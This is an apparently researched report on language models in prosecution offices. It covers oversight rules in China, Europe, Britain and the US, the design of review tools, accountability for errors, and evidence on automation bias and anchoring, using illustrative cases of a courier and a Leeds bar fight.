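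China's internet regulator has issued guidance on language models for government departments. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the rules as a "work orientation and basic reference" and gives AI the role of helping staff and "assisting scientific decision-making". The regulator also urges lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. Procuratorates are not part of the executive government in China, so the guidance may affect them only indirectly.

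European rules share the phrase "human oversight", but their wording differs more than the phrase suggests. The table draws on answers to the survey by the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors and shows the minimum review each rule requires when read literally.

| Country | Rule for prosecutors | Least review that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | A prosecutor must take the final decision when automated processing could interfere with someone's rights or obligations | Sign-off |
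| France | A prosecutor must verify and validate predictions in the traffic experiments | Verification |
| Montenegro | Prosecutors must verify all data they process with AI | Verification |
| Germany | The constitution requires human decisions and prohibits AI from generating them | Independent judgement |
| Luxembourg | Prosecutors must verify Copilot's information and may not substitute it for their own analysis | Verification and independent judgement |

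Luxembourg's rule is worded more strictly than Slovenia's but has less legal force, because it is an internal circular, while Slovenia's is part of its law on the prosecution service. A Slovenian court could still interpret "decision" to mean more than a signature. The council found that prosecutors' use of AI remains under-regulated and that countries lack a shared understanding of accountability. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, requires its parties to ensure accountability for harm to human rights but lets them choose how.

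Pizarro Zúñiga's principles for the Americas are more demanding. Offices may never fully automate charging, requests for custody or the negotiation of alternatives to trial, and people must always evaluate the results critically. Review should be "substantive, not merely formal". Offices should also record the input data, the model version, its output, the human review and the final decision. In the courier's case, such a record could show that Ma never opened page 31. The principles are recommendations that each country would have to adopt.

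In the United States, the general professional rules for lawyers mostly govern how prosecutors must review a model's recommendations. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) treats independent verification as part of a lawyer's competence, and the amount required depends on the tool and the task. Wallace (2026), in *Hardwiring Justice*, applies such duties to prosecutors. In Wallace's view, software may flag inconsistencies in a file, but it may not determine charges, recommend harsher sentencing provisions by default or cause an office to drop cases without human review.

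For charging decisions at the CPS, the Code for Crown Prosecutors matters more than the newer checks on generated letters. The Code requires prosecutors to consider each case on its own facts and merits, whatever software they use. This comes closer to requiring independent judgement than a promise to keep a human involved does.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the office using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,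 training and authority.

These duties make good review possible but don't require it in each case. Article 14 requires a check of the individual result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no such requirement for a draft indictment, so an office could train Ma well and buy software with a clear "reject" button, and Ma could still sign after three minutes.

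Under the EU AI Act, whether a prosecutor's tool is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act counts prosecuting bodies as law enforcement authorities, and its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. A European version of Shanghai's evidence-review agent would therefore probably count as high-risk. So would a version of Shihezi's "social danger" score, at least where it predicts new offences.

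A program that only proposes a charge is harder to classify. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems also includes those that help a "judicial authority" interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, but the Act does not define the term. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in 2019 for the law on European arrest warrants. It accepted French prosecutors as a judicial authority but rejected German ones, because ministers could give the German prosecutors instructions in individual cases. If courts took the same approach to the AI Act, the same charging program could be high-risk in France but fall outside this part of the list in Germany.

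A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, but this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals. A supplier might describe summarising the police file as preparatory. The bar fight in Leeds is a good reason to doubt that description, since the bottle left out of the summary could have settled the charge. An office that turned a general assistant such as Copilot into a tool for evaluating evidence could itself take on the legal duties of a supplier.

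These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Prosecutors in the EU are subject to the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In interpreting a similar rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, European data protection authorities do not accept a token gesture as human involvement. They expect the reviewer to consider the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes "meaningful human involvement" the test. A court that applied that standard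 to Ma might find that the machine had made the decision, despite the signature.

### Who answers when the draft was wrong

Suppose the courier spends four months in custody because of Ma's three-minute review, and the procuratorate drops the case after the messages come to light. Somebody may have to face discipline, somebody may have to pay the courier, and somebody has to prevent the next error. These need not be the same person or body.

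In China, Ma is responsible for a decision within a prosecutor's powers, and the chief prosecutor for one the chief made. Under the State Compensation Law, the procuratorate that approved the arrest would generally owe the courier compensation. It could recover the money from officials who committed misconduct such as violence or bribery, but not from officials simply because they trusted a draft.

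The courier would find it harder to bring a claim against the supplier. The SPC issued its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, and Lv (2026), in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, lists deepfakes, personal information, price discrimination and accidents with autonomous vehicles among its main subjects. None of these covers a suspect whom a procuratorate's software has misquoted. The procuratorate could complain under its contract, but a supplier that had promised 90% accuracy might reply that the promise allowed for errors like the sentence about page 31.

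Wu and Lin found in their fieldwork that the 206 system gives people an excuse to shift blame. After a wrong sentence, officials can blame the algorithm, its developer, or the prosecutor or judge who relied on it. The rules clearly make Ma responsible for the charge, but they do not establish why the draft was wrong or who should have noticed. Ma can blame the software, the developer can say its output was for reference only, and the officials who bought the system can point to Ma's signature. According to Guo and Yang, the person harmed may also find it hard to prove that the algorithm caused the injury.

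American professional rules leave the lawyer less room for this. Wallace's principle is that responsibility never transfers to software, so "the system recommended it" is no defence. The American Bar Association's model rules also require supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and assistants behave properly, and supervisors can be held responsible for a violation that they ordered, approved or knowingly failed to correct in time. However, since *Imbler v. Pachtman* in 1976, American prosecutors have had absolute immunity from federal civil rights claims for damages over bringing charges and presenting a case. A court or a disciplinary body might punish the prosecutor, but the person wrongly charged could usually recover no damages from the prosecutor.

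In England, a professional regulator can discipline the individual lawyer, while the CPS answers for the decision as an institution. The EU AI Act mainly divides duties between the supplier and the office using the system, and leaves the prosecutor's personal responsibility to national law. Pizarro Zúñiga proposes that each office name in advance the people responsible for designing, deploying, maintaining and updating a system, and the person who authorises its use. The office should also decide who can suspend it after a failure. With those names and a record of the model's version and output, an investigator could find out whether the error on page 31 came from a bad scan, a faulty update or the original design.

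The office's share of the responsibility is easy to overlook because it makes its decisions long before the prosecutor signs. If it expects Ma to finish forty files a day, it limits how closely Ma can read each one. Wallace therefore gives leaders a duty to write policies, train staff and monitor their work. The Blavatnik School reports that training in these tools is neither mandatory nor systematic in China. If a procuratorate disciplined Ma and changed nothing else, the next prosecutor would have the same workload and software.

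## How review is carried out at the desk and by the office

Ma would do the three-minute review of the courier's draft on a screen, and its design affects whether checking a sentence takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The tender for upgrading the Shanghai procuratorates' language model system, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, describes the functions a prosecutor would use. Others in the office may check the case later, under rules that apply to all procuratorates.

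### Tracing, editing and confirming a conclusion

The upgraded system must display a summary of each item of evidence and a statement of what the item proves. A source-tracing icon beside the text takes the prosecutor to the exact words in the scanned file. In the courier's case, the icon beside the supposed admission should lead to the answer on page 31, where the courier says the owner had lent the bicycle. Tang could then check the supposed admission in seconds.

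Another function links a conclusion to the documents it cites, but if a document has several pages, the link opens the first one by default. If an interview record starts on page 28, for example, the prosecutor would see the courier's name and address and have to turn three pages to reach the answer. A prosecutor in a hurry might see that the right document had opened and return to the draft without reading the answer.

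The prosecutor can edit any passage before confirming it, but editing disables the passage's source-tracing icon. This is reasonable, because the linked source may not support the prosecutor's new wording. However, it also makes a corrected sentence harder to check than an uncorrected one. Once Tang has rewritten the sentence about the interview, a supervisor can no longer click from it to page 31. Tang could have the model generate the passage again, but would probably lose the correction. A prosecutor who wants to keep every link working therefore has a small incentive to leave the model's wording alone.

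Regenerating a passage is more useful when the evidence has changed. If the police send the owner's messages, Song can add them to the cited documents and have the model analyse everything again. Prosecutors can also write their own instruction for selected documents, try it several times and add the answer to the report once they are satisfied. Rewording the instruction may well improve the answer, but a prosecutor who already believes the courier is guilty could keep rewording it until the answer supports that belief. The tender does not mention keeping the rejected answers.

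The prosecutor accepts a passage by pressing a confirm button. The system then marks the passage as confirmed, locks the text and disables regeneration until the prosecutor cancels the confirmation. The lock protects checked text from accidental changes. However, the tender does not require prosecutors to open the source before confirming, so a prosecutor can lock a false sentence with one click, while one who corrects it has to open the source page, read it and rewrite the sentence.

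The viewer also flags documents that the prosecutor has not read. This can help with omissions, which source tracing cannot. In the Leeds bar fight, it might lead the prosecutor to the taxi driver's statement about a bottle. It would help less with the suspect's account on page 112. The tender does not define what counts as reading a document, so the flag on the interview might have disappeared if the prosecutor had opened it to check the admission on another page.

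### What remains of the review afterwards

Suppose Ma confirms 20 passages in three minutes without opening the file, while Tang follows all 20 links in another case and finds nothing to correct. Both reports have 20 confirmation marks. To flag unread documents, the system must keep some record of what the prosecutor has opened, but the tender does not require it to attach that record to the confirmed passage or show it to a supervisor. The tender also does not require a record of how long the passage was on the screen or its wording before the prosecutor edited it.

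Annotations are the closest thing to a record of what prosecutors read. Prosecutors can highlight a page or write a comment on it, the system records the time, and colleagues can reply. A comment on page 31 would be good evidence that somebody had read that page. But prosecutors don't have to annotate anything, and they can delete their own comments.

The tender requires the system to collect logs from its servers and databases and use them to find faults, attacks and changes in the model's behaviour. The system must also protect its business logs from alteration, and these may well record which account confirmed a passage. The tender marks "non-repudiation", a cryptographic safeguard that stops users from later denying what they did, as not applicable on the grounds that the system doesn't need it. This seems a poor choice, because a record of who pressed the confirm button could become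 evidence in a disciplinary case.

*司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a guide written on behalf of a group that includes the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, sets stricter rules for AI agents in courts. Agents may not offer "judgment suggestions" or generate a conclusion at one click, and the software should intercept requests for either. Every workflow has to stop for human confirmation at each key decision, and the system must log everything the agents do.

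If the guide applied to procuratorates, Shanghai's automatically drafted prosecutor's opinion would probably violate it. Separate stops are better than one signature at the end, because the judge has to settle whether the courier borrowed the bicycle before the software moves on to the offence. But a judge can click through five stops without reading, and a log of the agents' operations would not show this unless it also covered what the judge did. The guide calls for the system to record the decision process as it happens, but does not specify how much of the judge's own work to include.

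### "Every case inspected"

The Supreme People's Procuratorate (SPP) issued provisional rules in February 2025 saying that every case should undergo a quality check. A final version took effect on 1 February 2026, according to the SPP's *SPP issues guidelines for case quality inspection and review* (2026). Reviewers grade cases as excellent, qualified, basically qualified or unqualified, and each procuratorate must regularly analyse the problems the reviewers find.

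Only prosecutors' checks of their own work can realistically reach every case. 李 (2025), in a commentary for the *Procuratorate Daily*, treats this self-management as central to the inspection system. Ma, for example, would be the first person to inspect Ma's own three-minute review.

Shanghai has ordered software to help with these checks through a separate tender, *检察管理子系统建设项目采购需求*, written for the provisional rules. In a prosecution, the software compares the police's recommendation with the indictment and displays any differences in the facts, the offence or the circumstances that affect the sentence. The prosecutor then enters a response to each difference. The comparison should catch copying mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth. But if Ma adopts the police's account of the theft and Song departs from it because of the owner's messages, only Song has to enter a response.

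Another check flags cases in which the prosecutor did not use the sentencing model. The tender has no check for cases in which the prosecutor accepted the model's recommended sentence unchanged. Not using the model isn't necessarily a fault, and the office may only want to find out why people avoid it. But the check is grouped with those for procedural errors and bad data, so a prosecutor could reasonably conclude that using the model is safer.

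Some of the self-checks would require a prosecutor to re-examine the evidence. In drunk-driving cases, the prosecutor has to consider how the police took, sealed and stored the blood sample. In fraud cases, the report should explain any difference between the loss the victim reported and the amount the prosecutor accepted. The software also extracts the defence lawyer's opinion from the review report, which could help a supervisor notice when the report does not address it.

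After the self-check, the system can assign the case to a checker in the same department, who sees the results and writes an opinion. The prosecutor may object to that opinion. The head of the department can approve the check or call a meeting, and the office's leaders can add their own approval. How much these steps protect the courier depends on what the reviewers read, because a superior who reads only Ma's report will find a coherent theft case with an admission.

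For closed cases, the tender provides for random reviews, reviews of key case types and special reviews of a particular problem. Its target is at least 2,000 online quality checks a month. The results count towards prosecutors' appraisals and promotions, which gives them a reason to take the checks seriously and perhaps also to be lenient with colleagues.

### A homicide case checked in ninety seconds

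刘, 王 and colleagues (2025) describe a similar scheme in Xi'an, in northwestern China. The city's procuratorate began checking cases with software in 2017, when staff still had to scan the documents page by page. The version launched in July 2025 applies more than 2,400 rules, up from about 300, and by October prosecutors had used it to check about 26,000 of their own cases. The account does not identify the software as a language model.

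One prosecutor, Zhao Jin, had the software check a homicide case after the arrest, before the indictment and again after the trial. The last check took a minute and a half and found no problems, which reassured Zhao. However, a clean result is better evidence that the file is complete than that the decision is correct. The software's standards cover findings of fact and the use of evidence as well as paperwork, but when the office used it in a review of 34 cases about the enforcement of sentences, the reported problems included misnamed cases and missing documents, along with supervision that was not firm enough.

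Software is also a weak check on other software if both work from the same text. If the courier's false admission appears in both the review report and the indictment, a program that compares the two documents will show that they agree. It would have to check page 31 to find the mistake.

Xi'an's human checks are more promising. For 12 types of key case identified by the SPP, staff can recheck the file after the software finishes. The system also assigns cases at random to reviewers from other offices, who never meet the prosecutor. The prosecutor can contest the findings, a full-time reviewer then looks at the case again, and a senior group makes the final decision. Reviewers are accountable for poor reviews. A reviewer from another office has less reason to avoid offending Ma, but still needs enough time to open the interview record.

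According to *“小智”上岗* (法律科技人, 2026), an agent in Huai'an, Jiangsu province, can check arrests, indictments and other documents for 50 cases at once. It had helped review about 13,700 cases since March 2026. A human reviewer would have to decide which of its warnings deserve attention.

### Training and feedback

Shanghai's supplier must give users at least three days of training. The course covers functions, common problems, settings and operating tips, and should teach participants to use the system skilfully. The tender does not mention practice in finding the model's mistakes. Half a day with ten closed files and ten faulty drafts would probably teach Ma more about page 31 than another lesson on the system's functions.

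Users can also rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down and add comments, which the developers can use to improve the model. The tender lists these functions under the general office assistant, with no equivalent for the evidence-review screen. If Tang corrects the false admission on that screen, the developers may never learn that the model misread an interview. Even a thumbs down would not help much unless Tang also explained whether the problem was a bad scan, a wrong inference or clumsy wording.

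### Review in British and American offices

The letter-drafting tool at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has separate roles for authors, reviewers and approvers, and an automated workflow passes each letter between them. Staff receive a guide to these roles and can report problems through a feedback channel. Together with the service's audits, these controls are more complete than those Shanghai's tender describes for the evidence-review screen, although the CPS applies them to letters that don't decide anything.

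The tool deletes its data once a letter is final, so an auditor could compare GPT-4's draft with the approved version only if a copy were stored elsewhere. The CPS could instead count the changes before deletion and record an edit rate without keeping the victim's details. More layers of approval don't guarantee a better check. A second review failed in the CPS's case against a child, which relied on a non-existent precedent.

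The checks on flagged video and legal research in Salt Lake County that Sim Gill described to KSL depend on the individual prosecutor. An office that wanted to test its video search could have someone watch a few complete recordings each month and note what the software had missed. This would take hours, but one person could do it for the whole office, and every prosecutor could use the result to judge how far to trust the transcript.

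### The figures that offices publish

None of the prosecution offices discussed here publishes how often its staff edit or reject a language model's output, or how long they spend reviewing it. They mostly publish figures on how much the models are used, such as those 周 reports for Hangzhou's Xihu district, 王 and 李 for Shandong, and 蔡 and 翟 for Heilongjiang. These figures could rise even if prosecutors were reviewing each draft less carefully.

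The closest figure to a rejection rate comes from the prosecution office in Wucheng district in Jinhua, Zhejiang province. Its program, Xiaozhi, may not be a language model, but it analyses the file automatically and scores a suspect's "social danger" on 106 indicators, which the office drew from more than 5,000 closed cases. By July 2025 prosecutors had used it about 7,700 times and adopted its result 99.7% of the time, according to the office's own pilot report, cited in a 法律科技人 article. The article also describes the assessment as 60% faster than a manual review.

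An adoption rate of 99.7% means that prosecutors rejected the result only about 23 times. If Xiaozhi had been wrong in 2% of uses, it would have produced 154 wrong results, and prosecutors could have rejected at most 23 of them. So either Xiaozhi was wrong very rarely or prosecutors missed most of its mistakes. There is some reason to expect high agreement, because the program first applies fixed rules to cases that clearly call for arrest or clearly don't, and scores only those in between. But the adoption rate does not separate the clear cases from the rest, and "adopted" might include results that a prosecutor corrected before using.

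Edit rates would be hard to interpret too. A prosecutor who changes half of a draft may be correcting serious mistakes or may just prefer shorter sentences. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that prosecutors don't read them. An office would learn more by planting errors in drafts for closed cases, giving the drafts to prosecutors as an exercise and counting how many of the errors they find.

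### Errors that survive a careful review

Simple arithmetic shows why that count matters. In the earlier example, a report with 20 conclusions, each 90% likely to be right, contained two errors on average. If errors were independent, only about 12% of such reports had none. Suppose a prosecutor reviews every report and catches 80% of the errors without adding new ones. This leaves an average of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 errors per report, or about 200 in 500 cases. Shanghai's system has to support at least 500 cases a month, so that many errors could remain in a single month.

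The table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors left per report | Errors left in 500 reports | Reports with at least one error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1,000 | 439 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 321 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 200 | 166 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 50 | 48 |

The last column assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer's chance of catching one does not depend on the others. If errors cluster, the same number will fall in fewer reports. The average number of errors left is the same either way, but it does depend on the 90% and the 80%. The 90% is the tender's target for accurate answers, and the tender's summary of targets gives no method for measuring accuracy. The 80% is invented, and may be too high for a reviewer with forty files to finish.

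Some errors are also harder to catch than others. Tang will probably notice if the report values a 2,800-yuan bicycle at 28,000 yuan, but may miss a plausible inference about what the courier intended. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors could therefore miss a disproportionate share of the serious ones. The calculation also covers only conclusions that appear in the report, so it doesn't count omissions such as a missing bottle.

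Better models would help. If each conclusion were right 98% of the time, a report would contain 0.4 errors on average before any review, as many as remain after a good review in the example. Reviewers who rarely see an error may become less alert, but even if they caught only half of them, 0.2 per report would remain.

A second reviewer who samples finished reports will remove few errors. If that reviewer checks 25 of the 500 reports and also catches 80% of the errors in them, they can expect to find eight of the 200 errors. The sample is more useful for measuring how much prosecutors miss. If the reviewer found eight errors in 25 reports, the office would know that its prosecutors were missing many errors and could look for a common cause, such as a kind of interview form that the model misreads.

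### The time that verification takes

Chinese pilot offices reported that drafting took about a third less time. At that rate, a review report that used to take three hours to write would take two. If following a link and comparing the text takes a minute, checking all 20 conclusions takes 20 minutes. Even if the two hours did not include these checks, the prosecutor would still save 40 minutes, so an office has little excuse for skipping them.

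Finding what the draft has left out takes far longer. At a minute a page, the 800-page file in Shihezi would take more than 13 hours to read. 潘 and 孙 report that the system there makes review dozens of times more efficient. That may be true of producing a draft, but it cannot be true of review if the prosecutor still reads the whole file. An office can save the most time only if it accepts less human reading.

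According to the same article, prosecutors can use the time saved to weigh evidence and apply the law. They will have that time only if the office does not assign them more cases. Shanghai's management tender includes a chart of each prosecutor's performance on eight measures. These include quality, but also the number of cases and the speed of handling them, which are easier to measure than quality.

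A prosecutor who cannot read the whole file can still read the interviews with the suspect in full. The courier's claim about the loan and the Leeds suspect's claim about the bottle were both in such interviews. Reading 60 pages of interviews takes about an hour, and the prosecutor would have found either claim whatever was in the draft. The taxi driver's statement would still be easy to miss, but a prosecutor who had just read about a bottle would have a reason to search the rest of the file for mentions of it.

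## Automation bias and anchoring

A prosecutor can read the interview, find the courier's claim about the loan and still keep the draft's version of events. Automation bias and anchoring both make this more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, when other available information shows the output to be wrong. Anchoring is the tendency for a first number or opinion, whether from a machine or a person, to influence a later judgement.

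Automation bias always involves a machine's mistake that a person could have noticed. Anchoring can occur without a machine or a mistake, because the anchor can be a colleague's guess or a number that happens to be right.

### Four prosecutors who propose eight months

Suppose a courier admits to a theft and the victim forgives the courier. The sentencing formula should then give seven months, but the system overlooks the forgiveness and displays eight. Four prosecutors each propose eight months.

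Tang has the owner's letter of forgiveness open beside the calculation, which lists a reduction for the plea but none for forgiveness. Tang shows automation bias by assuming that the system must have counted the letter somewhere and keeping the eight months.

Song distrusts the calculation and decides to weigh the case without it, but has already seen its figure of eight months. Reasons for a sentence of about that length, such as the courier's earlier convictions, come to mind more easily than reasons for a shorter one, and eight months comes to seem right. Song would have proposed six months without seeing the figure. This is anchoring, and a colleague who mentioned eight months could have had the same effect.

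A third prosecutor, Gao, knows that the system calculated the sentence correctly in 490 of the 500 closed theft cases on which the office tested it. Gao checks the facts that caused most of the ten mistakes and accepts the rest without opening the letter. This trust is reasonable, although the result is wrong. Gao could also have read the letter, so Gao differs from Tang partly in degree. But Gao used the test results to decide what to check, while Tang discounted evidence already on the screen.

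Ma has forty files to finish and accepts the number without opening this file. The cause is haste, since Ma would have accepted seven or nine months just as quickly, from a machine or a police officer, and with another half hour would have found the letter.

A judge who receives the four recommendations cannot tell them apart, but preventing each one would have required a different measure. More time would have helped Ma but probably not Tang, who had already read the letter. Song needed to write down a proposed sentence before seeing the system's. Gao needed a test that covered forgiveness. Sending all four on a course about automation bias would address only Tang's problem.

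### Following bad advice and missing what the tool left out

Researchers divide automation bias errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows a tool's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the tool did not report it. Tang made an error of commission, while the prosecutor in the Leeds bar fight case made an error of omission by charging the suspect without learning about the bottle.

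Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission. A researcher can give participants a wrong recommendation and count how many adopt it. To study omission, the researcher has to remove something important from a summary, give participants the full file along with it, and see who finds what is missing. With a realistic file, that could take each participant a day.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which an adoption rate cannot measure. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 recommendations are correct and a prosecutor adopts 90. These may be exactly the 90 correct ones, but if the prosecutor chose them at random, about 81 would be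 correct and nine wrong. The prosecutor would then have rejected only one of the ten wrong recommendations, along with nine correct ones.

Many experiments ask for a decision both before and after the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers then count how often people switch to the advice or, for numerical answers, calculate the "weight of advice". The usual formula is (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer). If Song first writes six months, sees advice of eight and settles on seven, the weight is (7 − 6) ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.5. The weight measures how far Song moved toward the advice, not whether the answer improved. In this example, the answer would have improved even though the advice was wrong, because the sentencing formula should have given seven months.

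### What the data on the 206 system show

Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, examined three uses of Shanghai's 206 system. In their data, cases took 23% less time when prosecutors used the system. As mentioned earlier, judges accepted 75.8% of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it, so the rejection rate was about 30% lower with AI support (24.2% compared with 34.4%).

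Wu and Lin's summary for the European Chinese Law Research Hub gives these percentages without the number of cases, the period or how they compared the two groups. Chance could produce some of the gap, and how much depends on the number of cases. The margin of error on the 10-point gap would be about nine points either way with 200 recommendations in each group, and about three with 2,000. Shanghai has enough criminal cases for the larger sample, so chance is probably not the main problem.

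Case selection is a bigger one. Suppose judges accept 85% of recommendations in simple cases and 55% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the system. If simple cases make up 70% of the AI-supported group and 35% of the other, the acceptance rates will be:

- with AI support: 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 55% = 76.0%
- without AI support: 0.35 × 85% + 0.65 × 55% = 65.5%

These invented numbers reproduce almost the whole gap, even though the system has no effect in the example. Prosecutors might well use the system more in simple cases, because developers trained it on similar past cases. This selection could also explain the 23%, since simple cases take less time.

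Shared software could also widen the gap, if judges took the 206 system's suggestion to them as confirmation of the prosecutor's figure.

Anchoring could also widen the gap, but only if an AI-supported number influenced the judge more, for example because the judge knew where it came from. Judges see the prosecutor's number whether or not a machine produced it, so anchoring should raise the acceptance rate in both groups.

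Even if the system did cause the whole gap, its recommendations might not be better in a way that matters to the courier. Guo and Yang say such tools are meant to bring sentencing recommendations closer to the judge's final decision, and acceptance by judges measures how well they do that. If Shanghai's judges had always been too harsh on thieves without a steady job, a system that learned from their sentences could recommend equally harsh ones and still have a high acceptance rate. Guo and Yang also point out that no data clearly show AI to be more accurate than officials in assessing detention, commutation or parole.

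Shanghai could learn more by turning on the sentencing function in a random half of suitable cases, without telling the judges which half. Random assignment would remove the selection problem. The judges would have to work without the system's figure in those cases. Experienced lawyers could then grade a sample of the recommendations against the case files, without knowing the source of each recommendation or what the judge decided.

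### The number on the screen

Wu and Lin's fieldwork is better evidence of the system's influence on prosecutors than the acceptance rates are. Prosecutors sometimes gave the displayed number more weight than it deserved, and found it hard to depart from it even when the facts of the case might have justified a different sentence.

Wu and Lin call this anchoring, but their description also fits automation bias. A prosecutor might stay close to eight months because it was the first number they saw, which is anchoring, or because a computer calculated it, which is automation bias. Both could be true of the same prosecutor, and they would be hard to separate in interviews because people rarely know why a number seems right.

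Experiments have separated anchoring from automation bias by using anchors without any authority. In the first study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), legal professionals read a case and then saw a sentencing demand from an irrelevant source before choosing a sentence. In the second study, participants learned that the demand was random, and in the third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. Their sentences shifted towards the demand in all three studies. Experience and expertise did not reduce the effect. This is probably because seeing a number makes people think of arguments that fit it, as it did for Song.

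If a number rolled on a pair of dice can influence a criminal sentence, telling prosecutors that the system's figure is "for reference only" will probably not eliminate its influence, because the label is meant to reduce the figure's authority and anchoring does not depend on authority.

Human recommendations also anchor judges, so the fair comparison is with a judge who sees a human recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A machine's number does introduce an anchor earlier, before the prosecutor has formed a view, and it can be the same number in thousands of cases.

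Suspects can be anchored as well. Wu and Lin give the example of a prosecutor who shows a suspect a predicted sentence of three to five years and offers to recommend the lower end in return for a plea. Three years looks like a concession next to that range. But if the system had missed a mitigating fact and the range should have been two to three years, the suspect would be accepting the top of the correct range.

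People can also have a rational reason to follow a machine's recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the explanation that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, who can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

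A prosecutor could know that seven months is correct and still propose the system's eight, because nobody will criticise a recommendation that matches the system. Teaching this prosecutor about bias would not change the recommendation. This fits Wu and Lin's finding that the 206 system gives officials an excuse to shift blame. A deviation warning would strengthen the incentive to match the system.

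An experiment with Czech prosecutors could help separate self-protection from anchoring. Ramos Maqueda (2025), in *Algorithms and Legal Decisions*, planned to invite all 1,250 of the country's active prosecutors and 80 trainees to recommend sentences in two invented theft cases. One group would see no score for the risk of reoffending, a second would see a score that only the prosecutor receives, and a third would see a score that the judge will see too. If prosecutors moved towards the score only when the judge could see it, anchoring would be a poor explanation, because a private score should influence them just as much. The registry entry lists 200 to 250 expected responses and contains no results. The score is also much simpler advice than a language model's draft.

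### Experiments with language models

In the largest of the recent trials, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a database of Pakistani law, along with training in how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

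The specific training greatly increased use. Judges who received it submitted about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who took the general course. Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that, at the median share of trained judges, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

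The trial is good evidence that a language model can help judges work faster, but weak evidence about automation bias. None of the three groups received deliberately wrong advice, so the trial does not show how often judges would have accepted it. Appeals are an imperfect substitute for such a test because a party may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. It will also take years to learn how many appeals succeed.

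In the chat logs, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning without much guidance. At 212 prompts per judge, that is roughly 40 substantive requests each. Automation bias would do the most harm in these requests, but the logs cannot show how carefully the judges read the answers.

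Trials with law students come closer to measuring errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level students completed six legal tasks with a legal research assistant that retrieves sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview reasoning model, or without AI. Students who used the research assistant handed in about as much invented material as those who worked without AI, but students who used o1-preview handed in more. The students were responsible for the finished work, so any invented material left in it was material they had failed to catch. Both tools are now old, and current models invent less.

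Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes another trial, in which four University of Minnesota professors had about 100 upper-level law students use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group used the model from the start and the other used it only to edit the final product, so, as Midwest Frontier AI points out, the trial did not really compare AI with no AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Revising with AI improved weak memos but made strong ones worse.

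The decline in the strong memos could be automation bias, if good students gave up their own correct analysis for the model's. Grading could also explain part of it. A memo that receives a very high mark has often had some luck with the grader, so a second version is likely to score lower whatever the student does. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reported a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on law school exams with GPT-4, where students at the bottom of the class improved and those at the top did worse.

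In a reply to critics on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, the Minnesota professors acknowledged that their tasks were artificial. A law firm partner who asks for a memo does not usually supply the sources and explain when to use AI. They also said they had not tested whether AI-assisted review is better than cursory human review, the comparison a busy prosecution office would want.

These trials measured productivity and the quality of finished work. They did not give participants a mix of right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each they accepted. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested ChatGPT on writing prosecution memos but did not study how readers respond to them.

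### When people ignore good advice

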